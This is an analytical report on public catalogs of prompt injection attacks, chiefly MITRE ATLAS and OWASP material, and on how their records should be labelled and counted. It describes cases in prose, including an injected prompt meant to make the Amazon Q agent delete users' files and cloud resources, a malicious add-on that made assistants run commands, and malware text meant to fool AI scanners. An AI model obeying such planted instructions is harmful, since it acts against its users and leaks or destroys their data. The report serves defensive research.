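# Public catalogs of prompt injection incidents and disclosures: what they include, repeat and miss

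## What a prompt injection record is and what a dataset of them is for

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Since the term was coined in 2022, security researchers, software companies and public bodies have published many accounts of such attacks, and several organizations collect them. A catalog is any public collection of records on AI attacks, flaws or harms, whether a database, list, blog or tracker, and a record is one entry in it. Most catalogs serve some purpose other than counting prompt injections, so anyone who wants a dataset of real prompt injections has to assemble it from these catalogs, after first learning what a single record represents.

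### Direct and indirect injection

Direct prompt injection occurs when the person using an assistant types a message that overrides the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content the assistant reads, such as an email. For example, a stranger could send an email with hidden instructions to someone whose assistant can read and reply to their messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the stranger's email along with the rest and forwards private messages to the stranger.

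The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In a direct injection, the attacker is the primary user of the system. In an indirect one, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page, a document or an email, and the user is often the victim. NIST also classes jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce material its developer forbids, as direct prompting attacks, so a search for direct injections will return many jailbreaks.

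Both kinds work because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside content reach the model as one stretch of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone slips database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by making the database treat whatever arrives through the form as data and never as a command. A language model can't enforce that separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and David C concludes that the weakness may never go away entirely. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise describes it as a problem that a company keeps working on. In a record, "fixed" therefore normally means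 that the vendor closed one route into one product.

### From a finding to a catalog entry

Most records begin with a researcher who notices that a product follows instructions in text it should only read. The researcher builds a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw that isn't meant to do harm, and sends it privately to the vendor. The vendor confirms the problem and changes the product. One of them then publishes an account of the flaw, called a disclosure, and eventually someone who maintains a catalog writes an entry about it. One example from 2023 involves MathGPT, a service that used the GPT-3 model to answer math questions. Prompt injection gave access to the host system's settings and to the key the service used to pay for GPT-3. The flaw was mitigated after disclosure, and the episode became a case study in ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI maintained by the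 American non-profit MITRE (2023).

A finding can drop out at any of these steps, including the early step of reporting it privately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one applied. Nine of the twelve systems allow public disclosure, and three allow the reporter to stay anonymous. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a researcher whose finding affects five companies has to file five reports, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields. Some people post on social media instead of filing a report. A finding can also be out of scope, since Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability program. A flaw that a vendor's own testers find and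 repair may never enter this process.

An authorized body, often the vendor itself, may assign the flaw a CVE, a public identifier for one software vulnerability. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, a CVE record is either reserved, published or rejected. Publication requires a description and at least one public reference. A reserved number requires neither, so there can be no public information about it for an outsider to put in a dataset.

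Findings are also lost at the last step. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog of 487 records on AI agents, systems that act through software tools instead of only answering questions. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. They admitted a record only if they could retrieve a supporting page and quote from it. When they closed the collection, 52 leads were still excluded for lack of such a page.

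The records that do reach a public catalog contain less than the researcher or vendor knew. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases seldom include an agent's written reasoning or other sensitive material from the session. Readers can therefore learn from a record that a hostile email worked but have no way to find out why.

Criminal attacks have no researcher to report them, so somebody has to notice the damage, trace it to injected text and decide to tell the public. The registry's make-up is consistent with this. Of its 487 records, 285 came from responsible disclosure or research demonstrations, and only five of those 285 involve harm to a real party. Another 110 describe attacks or attempts in the wild, and by no means all of these are prompt injections. The remaining 92 are failures with no attacker.

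### Weakness, demonstration, attempt, success

A record may describe any of four things, and catalogs often set them side by side. It may describe a weakness, such as an assistant that reads mail from strangers and can also send data out, without anyone having shown an attack that works. It may describe a demonstration. It may describe an attack that somebody tried, or one that succeeded. Three labels cover the cases in which someone has done more than point at a weakness:

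- *Demonstrated*: researchers have shown that the injection works on a real product or a realistic copy, with no hostile use known.
- *Attempted*: a hostile party has used it against real targets, with no evidence that it worked.
- *Exploited*: a hostile party has used it against real targets, and there is evidence that the model followed the injected instructions.

A bare weakness gets none of them.

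A source's title is a poor guide to a record's label. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the message. They called the flaw EchoLeak. A later paper on it has "real-world" and "exploit" in its title, which is fair in a sense, since the product was real and the attack worked on it. But nobody documented harm to a customer, and Kumar and colleagues label it as demonstrated, as does this report.

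Official terms also need translating into the ones used here. CISA keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and its definition of "active exploitation" includes failed attempts, even attacks on decoy machines, but not proofs of concept. An entry is therefore evidence of an attack but not of its success, so on its own it supports only "attempted" as defined above. The Agent Incident Registry divides its records by whether a real party suffered a consequence, which is a stricter test than "exploited". If an agent obeys a criminal's email but another safeguard stops the data from leaving, the attack counts as exploited with no realized harm.

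It can be hard to judge whether an injected instruction is hostile. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of the initial matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, notes to help AI systems summarize a page properly, self-promotion aimed at AI search, and text meant to keep AI crawlers away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. A site owner who tells crawlers to leave has planted instructions for a machine, but it would be odd to record that in a dataset as an attempted attack.

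### Three uses, with different demands

One reason to collect records is to rank risks, so that a security team knows what to defend first. The best-known ranking is the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP (2026) says the community behind the list has more than 30,000 members, but only about 29 people answered the survey that fed the 2026 list, and they ranked prompt injection first. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared that vote with 6,639 labeled public incidents. In the incident data, prompt injection ranked twelfth of twenty candidate risks, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. Lambros and Wilson lead the OWASP list, but their analysis is not an official OWASP release.

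They suggest that companies defend actively against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public. Another possible explanation is that the incidents come from three vulnerability registers and one database of AI harms, none of which would include a theft of one company's mail through a hostile message. The counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Uneven sources can also inflate a count. Misinformation ranks second by incidents but thirteenth by vote, largely because the harm database contains many deepfake stories. A ranking needs sources that cover each kind of risk about equally well, or at least a measured correction where they do not. It also needs categories that do not overlap and one record per event.

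Choosing which inputs a security test should attack demands much less of a dataset. The tester wants to know what carried the hostile text, what the system was able to do, and what it did. Completeness hardly matters, because a single good record can justify a test, whether it describes a demonstration or a real theft. Kumar and colleagues used the twelve kinds of system in their registry to sort InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. The cases covered only three kinds: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Passing InjecAgent therefore shows little about how a system handles instructions planted in an agent's long-term memory, for example, or passed between agents.

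The main limit on these records is missing detail. The registry has a field for the tools an agent could reach, but its value is "unknown" in all 487 records. Differences in vocabulary also make sources harder to merge. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, count more than twenty public datasets that describe prompt injection in incompatible terms, often sorting it by delivery route, by the attacker's goal or by how the text was generated. Anyone merging sources would be wise to keep each one's original wording alongside the new labels.

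Then there is frequency: how often do these attacks happen? This is the use people most want and the one for which catalogs are least fit, because a rate needs a denominator. For injections planted on web pages, the number of successes in a given period is roughly

pages that AI systems read × share of those pages with an injection × chance that the model obeys.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured the middle term in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. To measure the last term, they ran 5,200 controlled trials on 13 models. Smaller models reading plain text followed the injections up to 8% of the time, and compliance fell to around 1% or less when the page kept its structure. At the 8% rate, a small model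 reading archived pages at random would follow an injection on less than one page in a million.

That figure does not measure the risk of using an AI browser, because assistants do not read pages at random, attackers can put their text where assistants will go, and the phrase search misses unusual wordings. But every term in the product has a clear meaning, so readers can see which one is missing. It is similarly clear what Google's repeated scans measure. Google ran the same search on successive snapshots of the archive and found a 32% relative rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, which counts attempts and does not show how many succeeded.

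A catalog supplies the numerator of a rate but not the denominator, and the numerator depends on who is publishing. The largest source of records in the Agent Incident Registry is a single independent research site. If the count doubles in a year, the cause may be more attacks or one researcher publishing more.

### Who runs the catalogs

An entry represents different things in different catalogs, so the first thing to check before adding their counts together is what each catalog's entries represent. An OWASP entry, for instance, is a whole category of risk. The descriptions below draw mainly on comparisons by Kumar and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues.

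| Catalog | Who runs it | What one entry is |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS (case studies) | MITRE, with outside contributors | An account of one attack or research exercise |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project | A category of risk |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | An incident, linked to public reports of it |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD, the intergovernmental economic body | An incident or hazard, drawn from clustered news stories |
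| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC | An incident or controversy |
| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | A vulnerability or hazard in an AI system |
| CVE List | MITRE, with CISA as sponsor | One software vulnerability |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities | CISA | A CVE with reliable evidence of attempted or successful use |
| Agent Incident Registry | Kumar and colleagues | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability involving an AI agent |
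| Researcher blogs | Individuals and security firms | A write-up of one or more findings |

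## Using MITRE ATLAS case studies: incidents, exercises and technique maturity

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a convenient place to start a prompt injection dataset because each of its case studies describes one attack in detail and MITRE publishes them all in a single file. MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of how attackers break into ordinary computer networks. Both divide an attack into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. Prompt injection is one of the techniques in ATLAS. Each case study describes an attack and then lists its steps, matching each to a technique.

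MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as drawing on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. Both appear in one numbered series of case studies, so the total number of case studies is not a count of attacks by criminals.

### How a case study gets into ATLAS

Anyone can propose a case study. In March 2022 MITRE added a form to the ATLAS website that produces a case-study file, which the contributor emails to the ATLAS team for review. In the release notes, *March 2022* (2022), MITRE asks contributors to consider whether the attack compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system, and whether it affects a production or commercial system. Contributors also need permission to publish and should follow responsible disclosure. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the website checks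 each uploaded file against a template. This check can catch missing fields, but it can't show whether the contributor's claims are true.

Some accepted cases don't fit the 2022 wording. One describes malware whose prompt injection didn't work on any model the researchers tried, so it compromised nothing. Another describes Morris II, a self-copying malicious email that researchers tried on a test assistant. In practice, the standard seems to be the one that *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) gives for cases added that year: real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

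Colter and colleagues also say that they chose case studies to illustrate novel attack procedures. MITRE would probably not write up a tenth theft by a familiar method, so the number of case studies about a technique is weak evidence of how often attackers use it.

Companies that already work with MITRE may also have an easier route into ATLAS for their findings than outsiders do. Colter and colleagues list 15 partner companies, including Microsoft, HiddenLayer and Cato Networks, and MITRE worked with another security company, Zenity, to develop a set of techniques for attacking AI agents. Those four companies did the work described in seven of the 27 prompt injection cases counted below. There is nothing improper in that. MITRE also runs a separate, non-public scheme for sharing incidents.

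The public collection was small for years. It had 15 case studies in March 2022. In May 2025 the security company Trend Micro, announcing its own contribution, counted 31 accepted since 2020. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 33 for that September. There were 57 by the end of March 2026, and version 2026.07, released that July, has 68.

The collection doubled in ten months, partly because of changes at MITRE. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that MITRE made submission easier, moved to monthly releases and deliberately expanded its coverage of language models and agents. Their project alone helped produce more than 20 new case studies.

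### The fields of a record

MITRE's *ATLAS* data file (2026) gives each case study a number, a name, a description and a few short fields. The table shows those fields for EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw described earlier, and for an attack on the coding assistant Amazon Q.

| Field | EchoLeak (CS0059) | Amazon Q extension (CS0047) |
|---|---|---|
| type | Exercise | Incident |
| actor | Aim Labs | lkmanka58 (GitHub user) |
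| target | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Amazon Q VS Code Extension |
| reporter | (absent) | AWS |
| date | 2025-05-25, accurate to the month | 2025-07-13, accurate to the day |
| references | 3 | 5 |
| created-date | 2026-06-30 | 2026-01-30 |

*Type* has two values, Incident and Exercise. It is the most useful field and the easiest to misread, so it is discussed separately below. A record's description is no substitute for this field. For example, the MathGPT record contains the phrase "this incident" although its type is Exercise.

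*Actor* is whoever carried out the attack, which in an exercise means the researchers. The names need to be standardized before counting. The security blog Embrace the Red is the actor in five of the prompt injection records, but one record capitalizes "The", so a program that groups by exact text will count it as two actors. Half of the 18 incidents have an unknown actor, entered in three different wordings.

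The *Target* field can contain a product, a group of people such as "ChatGPT users", or a technical standard, so it does not always identify a victim. In CS0037, Zenity's researchers built a customer service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modeled it on one built by the consulting firm McKinsey, and then extracted customer data from it. The target is listed as "Copilot Studio Customer Service Agent", which a hurried reader could mistake for an attack on a company's customers.

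The *Reporter* field appears on 17 of the 18 incidents and on no exercise. It lists who revealed the attack, which is sometimes the company attacked. For Amazon Q, the reporter is AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also supplied the evidence that the attack failed.

A second field gives the precision of each *Date*. A 2023 demonstration against Microsoft's Bing Chat is dated January 1, 2023, with a precision of "Year", so a program that ignores the second field would mistake January 1 for the actual day. The date also marks different events in different case studies. For Amazon Q, it is the day the attacker changed the code. For a flaw in Claude Code GitHub Action, a tool that runs Anthropic's coding agent on software projects, it is June 5, 2026, when Microsoft published its findings. Microsoft had told Anthropic about the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic had fixed it on May 5.

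The *created-date* field is supposed to show when a record entered ATLAS, but it is only roughly reliable. According to the file, MITRE created its record of a malicious software package posing as part of PyTorch, a popular AI programming library, in February 2022, although the attack took place in December of that year. Counting records by creation date also gives 32 case studies by the end of April 2025, one more than Trend Micro counted.

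*References* are links to the underlying sources and the best way to match an ATLAS record with records elsewhere. Some lead to entries in the AI Incident Database or AVID. Three of the prompt injection records cite a CVE. They cover Amazon Q, EchoLeak and a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. References also show how much evidence supports a record. Five case studies in the file have no references, though none of the five concerns prompt injection. A case about a poisoned add-on for an AI assistant, discussed below, cites only a social media post by the researcher responsible.

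Six of the descriptions reproduce the attacker's prompt in full, in a formatted box. Anyone who uses a language model to sort or summarize the records will feed it working attack text, so it makes sense to remove those boxes first.

Older scripts may also break. The published sample code is written for a plain list of case studies, but version 2026.07 stores each case study under its identifier and puts the attack steps in a separate part of the file. MITRE also revises old records and renames techniques. For example, "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in 2025. A dataset should therefore identify techniques by code instead of name and record the ATLAS version for every row.

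### Counting incidents and exercises

Of the 68 case studies in version 2026.07, 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises. Secondary sources often don't distinguish between them. EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals, wrote of "57 real-world case studies" in ATLAS, but 40 of the first 57 in version 2026.07 are exercises. Trend Micro called its own contribution a real-world data poisoning attack, but MITRE lists it as an exercise. The record describes researchers who found thousands of exposed stores of software, some containing AI models, and explains what an attacker could have done with them.

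How many of the 68 records involve prompt injection depends on the counting rule. The simplest rule is to count every record whose name or description contains the phrase "prompt injection". That gives 21 records, only one of which is an incident.

That rule misses cases that describe the same thing in other words. A wider rule also accepts a record if its description shows an attacker placing instructions where a language model would take them up. This adds six:

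- CS0038, in which instructions planted in Google's Gemini assistant take effect one turn later in the conversation
- CS0041, on hidden instructions in the settings files of coding assistants
- CS0047, the Amazon Q case
- CS0054, on instructions hidden in the description of a tool that an agent can use
- CS0055, on a website that tricks an agent operating a computer into running a command
- CS0063, on calendar invitations that hijack Gemini

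| Records in version 2026.07 | Incidents | Exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All case studies | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Phrase "prompt injection" in name or description | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| The same, plus cases described in other words | 2 | 25 | 27 |

Some of these choices are debatable. In the Amazon Q case, the attacker altered the software that starts the agent, so one could call it a tampering attack that happened to use a prompt. In CS0064, researchers tampered with the template that prepares text for a model so that it added their instructions. It is not among the 27 because the attack is a backdoor packaged with the model itself, but another compiler could reasonably include it. CS0057 concerns Storm-2139, a group that built tools for getting past the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. That is jailbreaking, so a dataset that follows NIST in counting jailbreaks would gain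 one incident. With any combination of these choices, exercises outnumber incidents by at least eight to one.

Incidents are more common among the 41 ATLAS case studies outside the 27, where they account for 16, or about two in five. One likely reason for the difference is that a researcher can test a prompt injection on a commercial assistant with little more than an account and a crafted email. Another is that a criminal's injection can be hard to notice. Readers can't tell from ATLAS how much each reason contributes, and MITRE's choice of cases may matter more than either.

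A third way to count is by technique. Prompt injection has the code AML.T0051, with sub-codes for direct, indirect and triggered injection. This method has to count records rather than steps, because counting steps would count some exercises more than once. The Morris II record, for example, has two prompt injection steps, one for the researchers' trials of their prompts on public models and one for when the email assistant retrieves the message.

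The growth in prompt injection records needs the same careful reading. Prompt injection accounts for six of the first 33 case studies and 21 of the 35 added since. The next table groups these 27 records by year, once by the date of the attack or its publication and once by the date the record first appeared in ATLAS.

| Year | By date | By created-date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 6 | 0 |
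| 2025 | 13 | 10 |
| 2026, to July | 4 | 14 |

A chart of the last column would show nothing in 2024 and then a surge, much of it from MITRE adding older cases. In January 2026, it added an October 2024 demonstration against Claude's computer-using agent, and it added EchoLeak a year after its disclosure. The middle column is a better basis for a timeline, but its fall in 2026 doesn't mean attacks declined, because the year is incomplete and MITRE may still be adding cases from it in 2027 or later.

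### Type depends on who acted

Three of the prompt injection records show that the labels "incident" and "exercise" do not reliably indicate whether an attack worked or a test was harmless.

CS0043 describes malware called Skynet. Someone in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and the security company Check Point examined it. The program contained text apparently meant to persuade an AI malware scanner that the file was safe. Check Point tried the text on several models and did not find it effective. The rest of the program was also unfinished, since it displayed the files it gathered from the computer instead of sending them anywhere. MITRE lists this as an incident, although the malware was a prototype and so it isn't clear that its author had used it against anyone.

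CS0047, the Amazon Q case, is also an incident, and the attacker got further. On July 13, 2025, the attacker used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions to insert code into the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The code was meant to start an Amazon Q agent with a prompt telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources without stopping for approval. Amazon unknowingly included the code in a release on July 17, acknowledged the problem on July 23, and had withdrawn that release and published a clean one by July 25. According to AWS, no customer was affected, and a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so the prompt never reached a model.

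In CS0049, the prompt did reach the model, on strangers' computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, published a "skill", or add-on, for ClawdBot (now OpenClaw), a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices. The skill contained a prompt injection that made the assistant run a command and contact O'Reilly's server. Within eight hours, 16 users had downloaded and run it. O'Reilly used the access only to warn them, but could have taken over their systems. MITRE lists the case as an exercise.

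The best evidence of a model obeying injected instructions outside a laboratory thus comes from an exercise, and neither of the two incidents has any. The incidents differ from the exercise in who acted. The actor was hostile or unknown in both incidents, while in the exercise it was a researcher who meant no harm. This distinction holds across the file with one exception, CS0006 from 2020, in which researchers got into the private source code of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. MITRE lists that case as an incident, so anyone using the type field to identify hostile attacks should check it against the actor field.

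For the same reason, "Incident" does not mean "exploited". None of the 27 records has evidence that a model followed a hostile party's instructions. The 25 exercises are demonstrations, and the two incidents are attempts at most. A dataset built from ATLAS alone would contain no successful criminal prompt injection, though it could count Storm-2139 if it included jailbreaks. Given how MITRE selects its cases, a successful criminal prompt injection could have happened without appearing in ATLAS.

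### What technique maturity measures

Since September 2025 ATLAS has also had a field called technique maturity, which grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE defines three levels:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has been effective in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- *Realized*: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

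MITRE assigns these grades to techniques, not case studies, so they can't be copied into a dataset as labels for individual entries, even if the dataset also uses the word "Demonstrated". A technique can be graded Realized because of one incident and then appear in any number of exercises. In CS0001, for instance, researchers at Palo Alto Networks looked for ways around a detector of malicious domain names, and in one step they obtained a publicly available AI model. MITRE grades that technique, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, as Realized, but the case study is still an exercise. Similarly, EchoLeak would remain a demonstration even if criminals had used prompt injection against many other products.

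The definition of Realized also requires that a technique was used, but not that it succeeded, so malware like Skynet, whose injection failed in testing, could in principle support the grade. A sub-technique doesn't necessarily share its parent technique's grade. For example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, but its sub-technique for acquiring datasets is only Demonstrated.

Copying grades onto records would be especially misleading because some steps in the case studies never took place. The six earliest prompt injection records are all exercises, yet each contains a step coded as external harm, such as financial loss or a breach of privacy. In the MathGPT record, the harm listed is that the researcher could have used up the service's budget for GPT-3. In a 2024 exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot, it is the money a victim might lose by trusting false bank details. Anyone counting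 harms from ATLAS has to read the text of each step and leave out those that describe only what an attacker could have done.

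## Using OWASP material: the LLM Top 10, the exploit round-ups and the 2026 incident count

Unlike ATLAS, whose case studies each describe one attack, OWASP's best-known publication, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, describes kinds of attack. OWASP's individual cases are in its exploit round-ups and in a tracker attached to its separate Top 10 for AI agents. OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records to help rank the 2026 list. A widely repeated finding from those records is that prompt injection would not make the top ten by incident count alone.

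### Categories, codes and editions

OWASP (2026) describes the latest edition of the LLM Top 10 as a guide with explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations. The scenarios show how an attack might unfold, so they don't belong in a dataset of real events. The list's codes, such as LLM01 for prompt injection, are still useful because OWASP uses them to tag the cases in its round-ups.

The meaning of a Top 10 code depends on its edition. The table below follows *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, which sells security-testing software.

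| Code | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
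| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

Only the first two codes kept their meaning. A program that ignores the edition would misclassify supply chain attacks as excessive agency, which is harm from an AI system with more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. OWASP expanded even LLM01 in 2026 to cover instructions hidden in images or audio, instructions that persist in a system's memory, and the wider damage an injected agent can do.

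OWASP also counts more as prompt injection than an attacker's instructions overriding someone else's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, so an accident with no attacker could fall under LLM01.

Finding the current edition takes some care. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Chinese-language guide to the list, compared two pages of OWASP's website on August 5, 2026. The main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, while the resources page already offered the 2026 one. The new edition's cover was dated August 4, but a week later the PDF still gave its publication date as "to be determined". The year in an edition's title can also differ from the date on its cover,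 as with the 2025 edition, which is dated November 2024. It is safest to save the file and note the download date.

In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, after more than a year of work with input from over 100 contributors, including researchers and companies (OWASP, 2025). According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models used as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, using tools and keeping memory between sessions. Prompt injection is a danger in both settings, but the agentic list covers much of it under its first category, Agent Goal Hijack, so searching the agentic category names for "prompt injection" will miss relevant cases.

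The tracker attached to the agentic list records specific exploits and incidents, each matched to categories on the list. Like ATLAS, it mixes demonstrations such as EchoLeak with incidents such as the hostile change to Amazon Q. An entry is a useful lead to a source, but it doesn't show that anyone was attacked.

### What the round-ups include

The round-ups also describe particular cases, which OWASP finds online or receives directly. Anyone can suggest one through a form. In its introduction to the second-quarter 2025 round-up, OWASP calls the series "semi-regular", warns that the list is not exhaustive, and says it includes both documented exploits and research that uncovered vulnerabilities. Later editions also cover both. OWASP describes the second-quarter 2026 edition as "six selected cases" drawn from incidents and technical disclosures.

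| Round-up | Period covered | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | March to June 2025 | 14 |
| First quarter 2026 | January 1 to April 11, 2026 | 8 |
| Second quarter 2026 | April 1 to June 30, 2026 | 6 |

A chart of the last column would seem to show incidents falling by more than half, but only the number of cases OWASP chose to write up fell. The periods also make the counts hard to compare, because the 2025 "quarter" lasts four months and the first two round-ups of 2026 overlap by eleven days, so the same case could appear in both.

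OWASP published the first-quarter 2026 edition on April 14. OWASP (2026) again states that the report was not designed to be exhaustive, but the website Claw Times called it a "comprehensive" taxonomy of AI exploits. According to Claw Times, the report has eight cases, each mapped to both of OWASP's lists. At least one, GrafanaGhost, is an indirect prompt injection, and at least one has a CVE (CVE-2025-59528, in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications). The Flowise flaw lets an attacker run code on a server without manipulating a model, so selecting only cases with a CVE would be a poor way to find the prompt injections.

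The round-up's most prominent case may not be a prompt injection. Attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits against Mexican government agencies, and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and other data. The AI was the attackers' tool, whereas in an indirect injection it is the target. Members of the OWASP project described the case in SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. They also wrote that attacks were moving rapidly from theory to real-world exploitation, which may be true, but eight hand-picked cases aren't enough to show a trend.

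The second-quarter 2025 edition shows how much sorting a round-up needs. OWASP numbers all 14 cases as "exploits". Five concern prompt injection:

- instructions hidden in the descriptions of tools used by the GPT-4.1 model
- a leak of user data from ChatGPT
- CAIN, a way of writing a model's standing instructions so that it answers chosen questions harmfully and otherwise seems normal
- Skynet, the malware with a message for AI scanners
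- EchoLeak, under the title "M365 Copilot Zero‑Click AI Command Injection"

Four of the other nine are about deepfakes and other AI impersonation. Two concern the AI company DeepSeek, which left a database open to the public and, separately, sent South Korean users' data abroad without their consent. Both have "DeepSeek Data Breach" in their titles, so a program that matches titles might merge two unrelated events. In another case, researchers got into McDonald's hiring chatbot by guessing the password "123456".

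None of the five prompt injections can safely be labeled exploited. EchoLeak is a demonstration, CAIN is a demonstration at most, and Skynet is at most an attempt. The other two are harder to judge. OWASP writes that "attackers" carried them out and obtained data, but it names no victim, reports no financial loss, and gives the location of the ChatGPT leak as "Global". Someone summarizing a researcher's demonstration can easily describe it as an attack, so a compiler should find the original account before using either case.

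The category tags in this edition are unreliable too. Nine of the first ten cases carry the code LLM09, and only three carry LLM01. The LLM09 tags appear under names such as "Overreliance on AI Content", which comes from OWASP's first list. In the 2025 list, LLM09 meant misinformation. The nine cases include DeepSeek's open database and a flaw in NVIDIA software, neither of which depends on anyone believing a model's answer. Anyone who counted the codes would conclude that misinformation dominated the quarter.

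By the third quarter of 2026, OWASP was matching cases to the 2026 editions of both lists and adding published CVE references "where available", which makes the newer round-ups easier to link to other catalogs. The 2026 LLM Top 10 also has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and gives the version of each. Someone compiling records can use it to translate category names between frameworks, but not to tell whether two records describe the same event.

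### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Before 2026, OWASP ranked the LLM Top 10 on judgment alone. Prompt injection's first place in the 2025 edition is therefore evidence of what practitioners worried about, not of how often the attack happens. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to factor incidents into the ranking.

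The project built classifiers, programs that read each record from its vulnerability registers and harm database and assign it to a risk. It found 6,639 records with enough detail to use and left the other 1,075, about 14%, out of the ranking. If records with too little detail are more common for some risks than for others, excluding them would skew the ranking, and readers can't tell from the totals in which direction.

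"Records" is a safer word than OWASP's "real-world incidents" for the 7,714 entries, because the collection draws on vulnerability databases, which can list a flaw that no one has exploited. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the incident data shows what has caused real-world harm, but that claim is too strong for the same reason.

The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the records for one-quarter. Project leaders favored the vote because the list is a consensus product and because one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' collective judgment. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the records were far apart. Invicti also defends the weighting as respect for the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. But while hundreds of people contributed to the guide, only about 29 answered the survey.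 A vote that small is also noisy, which weakens the case for giving it three times the weight of the records.

It is also unclear how OWASP combined the two. Suppose it averaged ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth of twenty in the records, so its score would be

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75,

with lower scores being better. A risk that came third on both measures would score 3 and finish ahead of it. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency took second and third place in the final list, and OWASP found close agreement between vote and records for both. On an average of ranks, they would probably have beaten prompt injection. OWASP may instead have averaged scores, which would help prompt injection if it won the vote by a wide margin. In that case its first place depends heavily on the size of that margin among a few dozen people.

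### Competing explanations for the low count

OWASP's explanation, which it calls the "defense effect", is that strong defenses keep successful attacks out of public databases. This could plausibly happen when companies follow OWASP's advice to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Log entries stay inside the company, so the public would probably never hear of such an attack.

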